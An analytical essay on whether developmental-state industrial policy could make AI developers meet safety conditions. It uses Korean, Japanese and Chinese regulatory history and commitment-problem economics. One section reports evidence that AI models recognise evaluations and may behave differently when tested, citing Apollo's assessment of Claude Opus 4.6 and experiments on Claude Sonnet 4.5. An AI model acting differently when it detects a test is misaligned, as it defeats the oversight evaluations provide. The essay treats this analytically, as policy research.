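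The measure left out working conditions, pollution and often profit, and Korean consumers paid for some of the success because the home market was protected. But it was a much better way to decide which firms deserved another loan than a minister's impression of them.

### Whether safety has an equivalent

In AI safety, the nearest thing to an export figure is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can or will do. Testers might ask a model to break into a simulated computer network, try to talk it into helping with a weapon, or give it a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, and then score the results. An agency could set a maximum score for dangerous abilities, or a minimum one for resisting misuse, and withdraw computing power from developers whose models don't meet the requirement.

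Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and the results are less fixed than a customs receipt because they depend on the tester's effort. A model may fail a hacking task on the first attempt and succeed once testers give it better tools, more time or further training. An exporter with a quota had a strong reason to sell as much as possible, whereas a developer that could lose its chips over a dangerous result has a reason to stop testing early. A cursory test of a dangerous model can produce the same reassuring score as a thorough test of a harmless one.

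Outside testers reduce this conflict of interest, but they still have to decide for themselves when they have tested thoroughly enough, whereas Korean officials could rely on foreign customers' judgment.

Evaluations also cover only the dangers that testers have thought of, whereas export figures counted sales of any product, including ones that officials had never considered promoting. Tests for hacking and biological weapons would not detect a new kind of financial fraud, for example. Testers can add a test for it after the first case, but the developer will already have passed the evaluation.

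Accident records avoid some of these problems because they come from real use. They are informative about frequent, minor failures but say very little about rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster is the same every year and each year is independent of the others. After *n* years without one, the highest yearly chance that is still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

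After five years without a disaster, this figure is 45%. It falls to 1% only after almost 300 years. A ministry that judged developers on their disaster records would be rewarding luck for a very long time.

Tests can supply more observations, and the same formula applies to them. If a model passes all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the trials as it does in ordinary use.

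That assumption has become harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, Apollo Research, examined early versions but did not give a formal assessment. The model's output referred to being in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without many more experiments.

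Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it does not necessarily do so. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising tests in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour became more common in some scenarios. This distortion can arise without anyone intending it, because training that rewards good conduct in artificial situations may teach a model to behave well in situations that look artificial.

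Testers can respond by making scenarios more realistic, studying a model's internal workings or checking samples of its real use. Each method gives an agency some evidence beyond a single score, but requires specialists and time. None has yet produced a figure that a ministry could compare across developers every month, the way Park's officials compared exports.

### Conditions that officials could check

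An agency can check some safety conditions without measuring how dangerous a model is. It can check whether a developer gave outside testers access by the agreed date, reported a known incident within a set number of days, or held back a release until the tests were finished. A ministry could make chips or contracts depend on these conditions, much as South Korea made a trading company's title depend on its exports. South Korea's state-backed AI model competition already drops teams between rounds, so withdrawing support from an AI developer is administratively possible.

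Unlike export dollars, these actions have little value in themselves. A developer could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model. If its state support depends only on following procedure, it will get better at that without necessarily making its models safer.

Conditions on the model itself are easier to enforce when a test finds a danger than when it finds none. Testers who get a model to break into a well-defended network have shown that it can do so, but if they fail, the model may be safe or they may have missed a way to make it succeed. An agency could therefore suspend support when a test reveals a specified danger, but it should not promise continued support to every developer whose model passes.

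Premise 2 therefore applies to safety only to a limited extent, because a state can make support conditional on safety only if it can measure safety well enough to act on the result. Where it cannot, an official who wants to withdraw support from a national champion has to rely on judgement, while the company can point to a long list of tests it has passed.

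## How fast-building states have handled industrial safety

Under premise 3, a state that can hold companies to output targets can also hold them to safety requirements. Japan, South Korea and China have all had to control hazards in industries they were promoting. The best-documented cases show what officials knew about a hazard, why they tolerated it and what made them stop tolerating it. Because disasters and scandals attract more investigation than quiet successes, these cases cannot be used to estimate how often fast-building states fail.

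### South Korea's reactors and the forged certificates

South Korea builds nuclear reactors far more cheaply than Western countries do. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, compared recent projects in *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020). Two reactors at Shin Kori cost $2,410 per kilowatt of capacity, while projects in the United States and France cost about $8,600. The Shin Kori reactors took eight and ten years instead of the planned five, but many others in South Korea and China took less than six. Reactor type does not explain the whole gap in cost, since the European-designed EPR cost $3,222 per kilowatt in China and $8,620 in France.

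Korean nuclear construction costs also appear to have fallen over time, which is rare for nuclear power. In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler reviewed another team's figures for seven countries and found that only South Korea's costs seemed to decline in the modern era. They advised great caution about the Korean figures, which came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited.

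The figures also left out interest, which accumulates with every year of construction. If capital costs 7% a year, the NEA calculates that interest makes up 18.7% of the total investment in a five-year project and 32.4% in a ten-year one. Those shares imply that the slower project costs about 20% more in total, even if the concrete and labour cost the same. A reactor's owner can therefore calculate in advance what an inspector's delay will cost, but nobody can identify which accident it prevented.

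A country can build quickly and still regulate carefully. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) blames much of the overspending on Western nuclear plants on companies that started building before they had finished the design. At Flamanville in France, only about 40% of the detailed design was ready when construction began. If a country finishes a design and builds it repeatedly, inspectors have a stable design to review, although the same faulty part can also end up in several plants.

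Problems in South Korea's nuclear industry became public in 2012. In February the Kori-1 reactor briefly lost power, its emergency generator failed to start, and staff covered up the incident, according to Seed Daily's *S Korea nuclear contractor jailed for parts scam*. In November the government announced that suppliers had been forging quality certificates. World Nuclear News's *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reports that eight suppliers forged about 60 certificates, covering 7,682 components delivered between 2003 and 2012. The parts were not critical to safety, but two reactors were shut down while workers replaced the components.

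In a more serious case, inspectors in South Korea found in May 2013 that control cables at four reactors had failed their tests but received certificates anyway, according to Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013). These cables carry signals to a reactor's control systems during an accident, so a testing company has to show that they would survive one. Prosecutors charged officials at the testing company with faking tests, and officials at the state-financed company that designs the plants with taking bribes to accept the parts, according to The New York Times's *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013). By then, investigators had traced suspect components to 14 of the country's 23 reactors.

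South Korea's nuclear regulator halted two reactors and kept two others from starting. Nuclear power supplied a third of the country's electricity, and the country struggled to meet demand that summer. Six reactors were still idle in October, according to a Reuters report in Euro Weekly News (2013).

Investigators in South Korea found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors, and another 2,010 among 218,000 documents for eight more units, according to World Nuclear News's *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. About 1.3% of the first group were forged. At that rate, an inspector who pulled 50 documents at random would get no forgeries slightly more than half the time, and would still have to recognise any that did turn up.

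The government indicted 100 people. Kim's *From Nuclear Powerhouse to Nuclear Mafia* recounts that courts eventually sentenced 68 of them to a combined 253 years in prison. One was the president of the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, who had bribed a close aide of South Korea's president in return for favourable treatment.

South Korea had made its nuclear regulator more independent shortly before all this came out. One ministry had originally both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, according to the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which took over regulation. Legislators introduced three bills to create an independent regulator between July 2009 and March 2010. Parliament passed one in June 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan sped up the process, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The science ministry kept promotion and research, and the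 new commission took charge of safety and two institutes with technical experts.

The best evidence for premise 3 in the nuclear cases is that in 2013 the commission stopped reactors the country badly needed, over a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone. The state could punish the fraud severely once it knew about it, but its routine checks had missed a decade of forged documents from suppliers, and both investigations started with a tip from outside the regulator.

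### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (MITI's successor). Staff moved between the two. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

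After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa and gave it the power to demand documents. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Much of the commission's evidence concerned warnings that nobody acted on. By 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it no specific instructions. Regulators had earlier told operators that they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked the operators to write the justification. After the attacks of September 2001, American authorities ordered their plants to prepare for such emergencies. NISA learned of these measures but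 did not pass them on, and the commission thought they might have prevented the accident.

The commission described the relationship between NISA and the nuclear companies as regulatory capture, and its account explains why honest officials could have gone along with it. NISA knew less about reactors than the companies did and relied on their expertise. A stricter rule would also have implied that earlier approvals were mistaken, which could have helped residents who were suing to close existing plants. Both NISA and the companies therefore had an interest in finding the old reactors safe enough.

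An earlier scandal had exposed this weakness. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the government that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. Officials took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime revealed his identity to TEPCO.

In the English edition of the commission's report, Kurokawa blamed habits he considered Japanese, such as reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. South Korea's experience suggests that the problem is less specific to Japan than Kurokawa thought. The New York Times reported that experts there also saw a culture of collusion among closely tied companies, and the South Korean prime minister compared the industry to a mafia.

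Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which it attached to the environment ministry. The law restricts the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga-2 reactor restart because the regulator could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the rules adopted after the Fukushima accident, and NISA seems very unlikely to have made the same decision.

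### Japan's pollution laws of 1970

Japan went through a similar reversal four decades earlier. In 1956 doctors in Minamata, a fishing town in the south, reported an unknown disease of the nervous system. By October they had found 40 patients, of whom 14 had died. The cause was mercury in the waste water from Chisso's chemical factory. The mercury had built up in the fish that local people ate.

Researchers at Kumamoto University identified organic mercury as the likely poison in 1959. That year Hajime Hosokawa, the director of Chisso's hospital, fed the factory's waste water to a cat, which developed the disease, but Chisso kept the result secret. The factory made acetaldehyde, a raw material for the plastics industry that MITI was building up, and the government let production continue.

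The government did not officially attribute the disease to Chisso until September 1968, four months after the company had stopped using the process. Another outbreak had appeared between August 1964 and July 1965 in Niigata, hundreds of kilometres away. About 13,000 people applied for recognition as victims and only about 3,000 received it, according to the Embassy of Japan in Azerbaijan.

Japan's government negotiated with companies over entire industries, but it did not use its legal powers to make the factory at Minamata clean its waste water. Parliament passed a water quality law in 1958, after fishermen protested violently in Tokyo. The law's standards applied only in areas that the government designated, and officials did not designate Minamata Bay. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held the national and local governments liable for failing to stop the pollution from 1960 onwards.

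In Japan, pressure to control pollution came from outside the ministries. Victims of Minamata disease and three other pollution diseases began going to court in 1967. Cities run by opposition politicians moved ahead of the national government. Yokohama negotiated pollution agreements with individual companies from 1964, and Tokyo adopted stricter rules than the national ones in 1969. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party began to worry that it would lose elections because of public anger, and companies feared that protests would disrupt their plants, according to *Pollution Diet* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

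Japan's parliament passed all 14 pollution bills before it in a special session from 24 November to 18 December 1970, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *Japanese Environmental Pollution Experience*. One of them removed a clause in the 1967 framework law that required environmental protection to be in harmony with economic development. The government set up an Environment Agency the following year. After victims of all four diseases won their cases between 1971 and 1973, companies could expect to pay for the harm they caused.

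Pollution in Japan then fell quickly. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, dates the fall in air and water pollution to the 1970s and 1980s. The Environment Agency had little political power but still imposed strict emission limits on cars, according to Country Studies. The government also used familiar tools of industrial policy, including low-interest loans from the state development bank for pollution equipment. A 1973 law charged factories according to how much sulphur dioxide they emitted and used the money to compensate people with lung disease.

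Mori's *Development and Environmental Policy under Neo-Corporatism* reports two explanations for Japan's success in controlling pollution. Foreign assessments, including one by the OECD, credited direct administrative control, technology and local initiatives. Two Japanese committees added that these measures resulted from a fierce protest movement. The two explanations are compatible because the state already had the means to discipline companies in the 1950s, and it used them against pollution after voters, courts and mayors pressured it to act.

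### China's campaign against smog

China's leaders had a less direct stake in elections, but they too responded to public anger. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter, and these were often worse than the official figures. In January 2013 smog pushed the embassy's readings past the top of its scale.

That September the central government issued a plan for the years to 2017. The region around Beijing had to cut its concentration of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, by 25%. The regions around Shanghai and Guangzhou had to cut theirs by 20% and 15%. Beijing itself also had to keep its concentration to about 60 micrograms per cubic metre. Local officials' careers depended on such targets, as they had long depended on economic growth.

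Official measurements show that Beijing's average PM2.5 level fell 35%, from 89.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017. Favourable weather in late 2017 helped, but satellites also recorded cleaner air across China during these years. Officials closed or upgraded factories and restricted coal burning. Some went too far and removed coal stoves from villages in northern China before the villages had gas, and in the winter of 2017 the environment ministry had to allow coal again where there was no alternative.

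The same career incentives had encouraged officials to falsify pollution readings. Before the campaign, local environmental bureaus collected the data and sent them to Beijing, where nobody validated them. An official could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) measured the extent of this falsification by studying the introduction of automatic reporting at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities.

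Their method, regression discontinuity, looks for a sudden jump on the day a station switched over. In simplified form,

reported pollution = *β* × automatic + trend before the switch + trend after the switch + weather, season and station effects + error,

where "automatic" is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, and *β* is the size of the jump. They looked at PM10, a broader class of particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations had measured it before and after with the same equipment. If officials had been honest, *β* should have been close to zero, since the air does not change because a station starts sending its data directly to Beijing.

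Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-switch average, but satellite measurements showed no jump. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the effect separately for 74 cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. Under-reporting tended to be greater in poorer and more polluted cities. A city's record of corruption convictions did little to predict under-reporting, which suggests that ordinary officials under pressure falsified figures too.

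The pattern across pollutants also points to career incentives. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had the most reason to falsify that reading. After the switch, nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide readings did not change significantly.

Automatic stations made cheating harder. They sent readings to the central government in real time, and the system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations conflicted. Websites and phone apps published the readings every hour. Residents used them, and online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch. By the end of 2014 the network was due to cover 367 cities.

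Officials still found ways to interfere. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air intakes of monitoring equipment, and a court later jailed them. In Linfen, another heavily polluted city, a court convicted 16 people in 2018 of tampering with six stations about a hundred times. Physically tampering with the machines is riskier than changing a number in an office, and it leaves readings that look odd beside those of nearby stations.

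### What made the difference

| Case | Who measured the hazard | Where the regulator stood | When strict control came |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's reactors | Companies in the supply chain certified parts | Separate from the promoting ministry from 2011 | After Fukushima and the tip-offs, but before an accident at home |
| Japan's reactors | TEPCO assessed its own plant, and NISA relied on it | Inside the promoting ministry until 2012 | After three meltdowns |
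| Japan's pollution | University researchers identified the poison, but officials did not act | No environment agency until 1971 | After deaths and lawsuits |
| China's smog | Local governments until automation, then a central network | A separate ministry, but local bureaus depended on local leaders | After decades of illness |

Independent measurement did the most to expose hidden hazards. In each country, the people who gained from production also controlled information about its dangers, and officials learned the truth from someone with different interests, such as a whistleblower, a university or a foreign embassy. But in the Minamata case, the government took nine years to admit what the university had found, which shows that evidence alone can fail to persuade a determined ministry.

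A separate regulator helped in the nuclear cases, where it had to refuse particular companies. Separation mattered less for air pollution. Japan's Environment Agency was weak and China's environment ministry had no independence from the Communist Party, yet both countries cleaned up their air because political leaders wanted results. A regulator that depends on political leaders' priorities can lose its power when those priorities change. A formally independent regulator can also fail if it relies on the industry for information.

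Developmental states usually imposed safety constraints after harm had occurred, but so did other states. The United States adopted its modern Clean Air Act in December 1970, the same month Japan's special session ended, after American cities had suffered years of smog. Nuclear power is a partial exception, because the United States split its Atomic Energy Commission into separate agencies for promotion and regulation in 1974, five years before its worst nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island. South Korea is another, because it chose to learn from a neighbour's disaster.

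Premise 3 therefore holds only under certain conditions. Skills in setting targets, financing equipment and disciplining managers carried over to pollution control once leaders made it a priority. But those skills did not lead leaders to choose that priority or prevent companies and officials from misreporting the results.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI raises much the same institutional problems. A developer that tests its own models has the same conflict of interest as the Korean supplier that needed a certificate for its cables. An agency could reduce this conflict by choosing outside testers, keeping their raw results and repeating a sample of the tests. The Korean tip-offs also strengthen the case for protecting staff who come forward.

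The conflict between promotion and supervision also arises in AI. In South Korea, for example, the science ministry does both. A ministry that has spent public money on a national model has an incentive to believe the model is safe, much as NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, had an incentive to believe that reactors it had already approved were safe.

Tying careers or subsidies to a safety score may also encourage people to manipulate the score. Officials in China's cities reduced air pollution, but where they controlled the readings, they also manipulated them. A developer that controls its own incident log could similarly classify a serious event as minor.

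### Where it breaks down

Reactors stay in one place, so South Korea's regulator knew where every plant with suspect cables was, and workers could replace the parts before the reactors ran again. By contrast, no one can recall copies of an open-weight AI model or weights that have been stolen.

Smoke and mercury are also easier to measure than the risks of AI. Scientists can agree on micrograms per cubic metre, and the Chinese study could compare official readings with satellite data that mayors did not control. There is no comparable way to check an AI developer's test scores, though some harms from AI, such as fraud losses or hacks of hospital systems, leave records that an agency could count.

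Some of the harms people fear from AI have no precedent. Reactor engineers could study earlier accidents and calculate how fuel would behave without cooling, but experts still disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control, how it would happen and what the warning signs would be. An official who wants to delay a model because of this risk cannot point to patients, as the doctors in Minamata could, and will find it harder to persuade a ministry that already knows what it would lose by waiting.

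Governments have usually imposed controls after harm occurs, which is especially risky with frontier AI. Japan could tighten its laws after Minamata because the poisoning had affected particular places and the factories were still there to regulate. An AI disaster that spread worldwide or could not be reversed might leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards. Governments would have to act on smaller incidents, near misses or accidents abroad, as South Korea did after Fukushima.

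AI regulators also have less time to act than nuclear regulators. A reactor takes five years or more to build, and an inspector can intervene at many points during that time. AI developers release new models within months of one another, so a regulator that needs two years to obtain a law or investigate a tip may have to deal with several generations of models at once.

AI is easier to control than nuclear reactors in one respect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, and customers may be able to use a competitor's model or an older version. South Korea had no quick substitute for its idle reactors. This advantage will shrink if hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on a single model, because a shutdown order would then interrupt their work.

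## What makes a safety condition credible

A government that can discipline a developer may still choose not to. Premise 4 requires developers to expect that officials will look for breaches and punish them, even if this slows growth or embarrasses a national champion. Announcing a rule does not create that expectation, because developers also consider what the government will want when it has to enforce the rule, a difficulty economists call the commitment problem.

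### Why well-meaning governments go back on their rules

The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that always picks the best policy for the current situation can do worse than one bound by a rule. Milton Friedman had earlier argued for rules on the grounds that officials know too little about the effects of their policies. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to officials who know those effects exactly and want what their citizens want.

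One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses exist, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for levees it never wanted. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

Suppose a developer has trained a model without running the required tests and has announced a launch date. It has already spent the money on training, customers are waiting, and a delay looks expensive. An official who considers only that launch may sensibly grant an exemption, but developers who expect this have little reason to prepare for the tests.

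Kydland and Prescott express the problem with two periods. In the first, firms make a choice, *x*₁, that depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, *π*₂. By the time the government sets *π*₂, the firms have already chosen, so it adjusts the policy until

direct effect of *π*₂ on welfare = 0.

The best plan made in advance satisfies a different condition:

direct effect of *π*₂ on welfare + (effect of expected *π*₂ on *x*₁ × effect of *x*₁ on welfare) = 0.

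For AI, *x*₁ could be the care a developer takes during training and *π*₂ the strictness of enforcement afterwards. The term in brackets is then the value of the extra care developers take because they expect strict enforcement. An official who chooses the strictness after training ignores this term, because the choice can no longer change how carefully the company trained its model.

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future and still faces the problem. It can also arise without a greedy ruler or citizens with conflicting goals. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that it can arise in a society of identical households.

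Giving in may not even buy much growth. Kydland and Prescott's main example concerns inflation, where

unemployment = natural rate + *λ* × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

and *λ* is a positive constant. A government can lower unemployment by surprising people with inflation, but not once they expect it to try. Inflation then ends up higher and unemployment stays the same. Exemptions from safety tests could work similarly. A developer that is sure of enforcement can schedule its tests during training and may still launch on time. One that expects an exemption schedules nothing, so enforcing the rule now means a long delay. Officials' own leniency has created part of the cost that makes them reluctant to enforce.

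Binding rules have a serious drawback for AI because their drafters cannot foresee how the technology will change. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for instance, may come to cover harmless models. A government can reduce this problem by fixing the procedure and penalty in law while letting technical staff update the tests.

### Why unlimited power weakens promises

The history of English public debt suggests that a developmental state with few legal restraints cannot overcome the commitment problem by strength alone. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) compared the Crown's borrowing before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed King James II and limited the powers of later monarchs.

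Earlier kings could change the terms of a loan after they had the money. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the lenders until 1628.

After 1688 the government had less power to cheat its lenders, and they lent it far more money on better terms. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change a loan's terms, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented people with wealth, including potential lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

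This is one country's experience, and North and Weingast acknowledge that they set aside much of the economic and religious background. The later Stuart kings had already improved how they borrowed before the Revolution. The first long-term loans after it were still expensive, which suggests that lenders waited to see whether the new arrangements would last.

North and Weingast say a ruler can become trustworthy by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting constraints that make promises hard to break. They doubt that reputation alone is enough. It works while the ruler expects to need the same lenders again, but Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Rulers also defaulted during major wars, when survival mattered more to them than future credit. A government that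 believes it is in a race for AI leadership may reason similarly.

The English case concerns promises to lenders, whereas a safety condition is a threat against a firm. A ruler with unlimited power can impose harsh penalties, but can also waive them for a favoured company. The threat also implies a promise that a firm that meets the condition will keep its support. If officials can withdraw that support anyway, as many Koreans believed they did with the Kukje group, a firm gains little by complying.

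Parliament made the Crown's promises believable to lenders because lenders had influence there. By the same reasoning, a safety commitment should be most believable where the people an accident would hurt, or their representatives, can block an exemption or challenge it in court.

### Four tests

A credible safety condition passes four tests:

1. Officials can detect a breach.
2. The sanction costs the firm more than it gains from the breach.
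3. The state is willing to bear the cost of applying the sanction.
4. Outsiders can see whether the state applied it.

Visible enforcement makes a safety condition more credible because other developers learn from how officials treat the first offender. A secret fine may correct one company, but its competitors learn nothing. Secret exemptions are worse, since the officials who grant them avoid criticism and can easily grant more.

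An agency may issue few penalties because its threats are credible and firms comply, or because nobody checks whether they do. Outsiders can tell which only if the agency publishes how many inspections it carried out and what it found.

North and Weingast could infer lenders' trust from interest rates. For safety conditions, the nearest equivalent may be what developers do before anyone threatens them with a penalty. If they hire testers, schedule time for tests before a launch and postpone the launch when testing runs late, they probably expect enforcement.

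### The firm's calculation

A simple inequality combines the chance of detection with the size of the sanction. A firm that cares only about money complies if

*q*(*S* + *L*) ≥ *C*,

where *q* is the chance that officials detect a breach, *S* is the fine, *L* is the value to the firm of the support the state can withdraw, and *C* is the cost of complying. That cost includes sales lost through a later launch as well as the testers' wages.

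South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. If complying would cost a developer a hypothetical $10 million, the developer would save more than $9.9 million by breaking the rule and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

Now suppose the state has also promised the developer future chips worth $100 million. With only a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss in millions of dollars is

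0.2 × (0.021 + 100) ≈ 20,

which is twice the cost of complying. The threat would still work if the chance of detection were 10%.

This calculation assumes that officials always act on the breaches they detect. If developers expect them to act on only a third, the expected loss falls to about $6.7 million and the threat fails. Arbitrary punishment also weakens the threat, though it has to be very common to make the threat fail by itself. If the developer had a 50% chance of losing its chips for political reasons whatever it did, complying would save it about $10 million, roughly what compliance costs. Lower levels of forgiveness and arbitrary punishment can make the threat fail when combined. With a 30% chance that officials forgive a breach and a 30% chance that they take the chips for unrelated reasons, the benefit of complying is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × $100 million = $9.8 million, slightly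 less than the cost.

The value of *L* also depends on the developer's alternatives. If the developer could replace the state's chips by renting others for an extra $30 million, it stands to lose only that amount. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $6 million, and the developer skips the tests.

The threat shrinks further as the state delivers its support. Say the chips arrive in four batches worth $25 million each. After two deliveries, the state can still withhold $50 million, which is just enough to make complying worthwhile. After three, the expected loss is $5 million, and after four, the developer faces only the fine. Officials might try to reclaim delivered chips, but the developer could fight them in court while the chips lost value.

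Park's government had less of this problem because Korean firms kept needing new loans. An AI agency could recreate that dependence by lending developers time on state-owned computers instead of giving them chips. It could also hold back the largest batch until the tests are finished, or make admission to the next support programme depend on conduct in this one.

None of these measures would be enough if complying were very expensive. If a three-month delay cost a developer $150 million in sales, the developer would not wait even if it were certain to lose $100 million in chips for refusing.

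### The state's calculation

A government has reason to apply a sanction if

*D* ≥ *G*,

where *D* is the harm it avoids and *G* is the growth it loses, both as the government itself values them.

To continue with invented figures, suppose officials think an untested model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage, so that *D* is $50 million. If the country has ten similar developers, customers of the punished company can go elsewhere. Officials might then estimate the lost growth at $20 million, so they would enforce the rule. But if the company is one of only two national champions, the government may have planned power stations and public services around it and tied its prestige to the company's next model. The lost growth might then be $400 million, and officials would not enforce the rule. The company can make the same estimate, so it ignores the threat even though it has $100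 million in chips to lose.

The more a state gives a company, the more it can threaten to withdraw, but the more it loses if the company fails. South Korea faced this problem with Daewoo. A government can limit its losses by supporting several rivals, so that another company can take over the chips and staff of one that breaks the rules. Park's government did something similar when it transferred Shinjin's car business to Daewoo.

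The value of *D* depends on whose losses officials count. They may give little weight to damage in other countries or to future victims. Timing also matters, because officials can still prevent harm from a model before its developer publishes the weights. Afterwards, copies are in circulation, and punishing the developer mainly affects how it and others behave next time.

*D* should also include the effect on later behaviour. If excusing one company led others to skip their tests, adding $200 million in expected harm, *D* would rise from $50 million to $250 million. This would still not justify a sanction that cost $400 million in growth, but it could justify a milder one, such as withholding a quarter of the champion's chips, which might cost the country $100 million. The firm would then have only $25 million at stake, so officials would have to raise the chance of detection from 20% to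 40% to make it comply. Better inspection can therefore partly replace harsh punishment, and a growth-minded government may accept inspectors more readily than the loss of a champion.

Premise 4 is least likely to hold for a country's leading developers, whose models may also be its most dangerous. It is more likely to hold where a state supports several competing developers and inspects them well.

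### How large the fines are

Most maximum fines in current laws are far too small to change the calculation in the example. The table applies them to the same invented $10 million cost of complying, assuming the state has no support to withdraw.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine for a company | Could the fine alone deter a breach that saves $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $21,000) | No |
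| China | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law; 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover under the personal data law | Only a turnover-based fine on a large company |
| Vietnam | 200 million dong (about $7,600), from 22 December 2026 | No |
| European Union | €15 million (about $17 million) or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, if detection is likely enough |
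| California | $1 million per violation | Only with ten or more violations |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, from 2027 | Only with four or more violations |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. (The act's highest fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for banned uses such as social scoring.) With a €15 million fine, complying is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is at least about 60%. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $300 million, and a chance of just over 3% is enough. Linking fines to turnover keeps them meaningful as companies grow, whereas the fixed amounts in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act become trivial for the largest developers.

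China has no single AI law, so its penalties come from several statutes. The penalty based on turnover applies only to serious misuse of personal data. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) reports that Vietnam's maximum penalty comes from a decree on the digital technology industry. Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) gives the decree's starting date and lists AI violations among its topics. The decree may not cover every duty in the separate AI law that Vietnam's parliament passed in 2025.

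South Korea's fine is small, and companies that breach some safety duties risk it only if they ignore a corrective order. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a company that fails to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI can be fined directly, but one that neglects the safety measures for high-impact systems first receives a corrective order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the same procedure for the safety duties on models above the compute threshold. The International Trade Administration notes that the government is generally deferring fines for at least a year.

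The law also requires some foreign companies, such as those with yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won, to appoint a Korean representative. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine for not appointing one is 0.003% of yearly revenue.

### Suspensions and licences

An order to stop a service can hurt a company far more than these fines. South Korea's science ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). If a service earned $1 million a day (another invented figure), a month's suspension would lose the company $30 million, more than 1,400 times the maximum fine. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market. Chinese authorities can suspend a company's business, close its app or revoke its licences.

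Companies still need a reason to obey such an order. South Korea's AI law again sets a fine of up to 30 million won for defying one. A Korean company that depends on the ministry for chips and contracts would probably obey anyway, but a foreign company without such ties has less to lose.

Governments can often suspend foreign products with little harm to their own industries. In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority announced a temporary halt to new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek because of privacy concerns, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The step was quick and public, but it did not set back a Korean national champion, so it provides little evidence about how officials would treat one.

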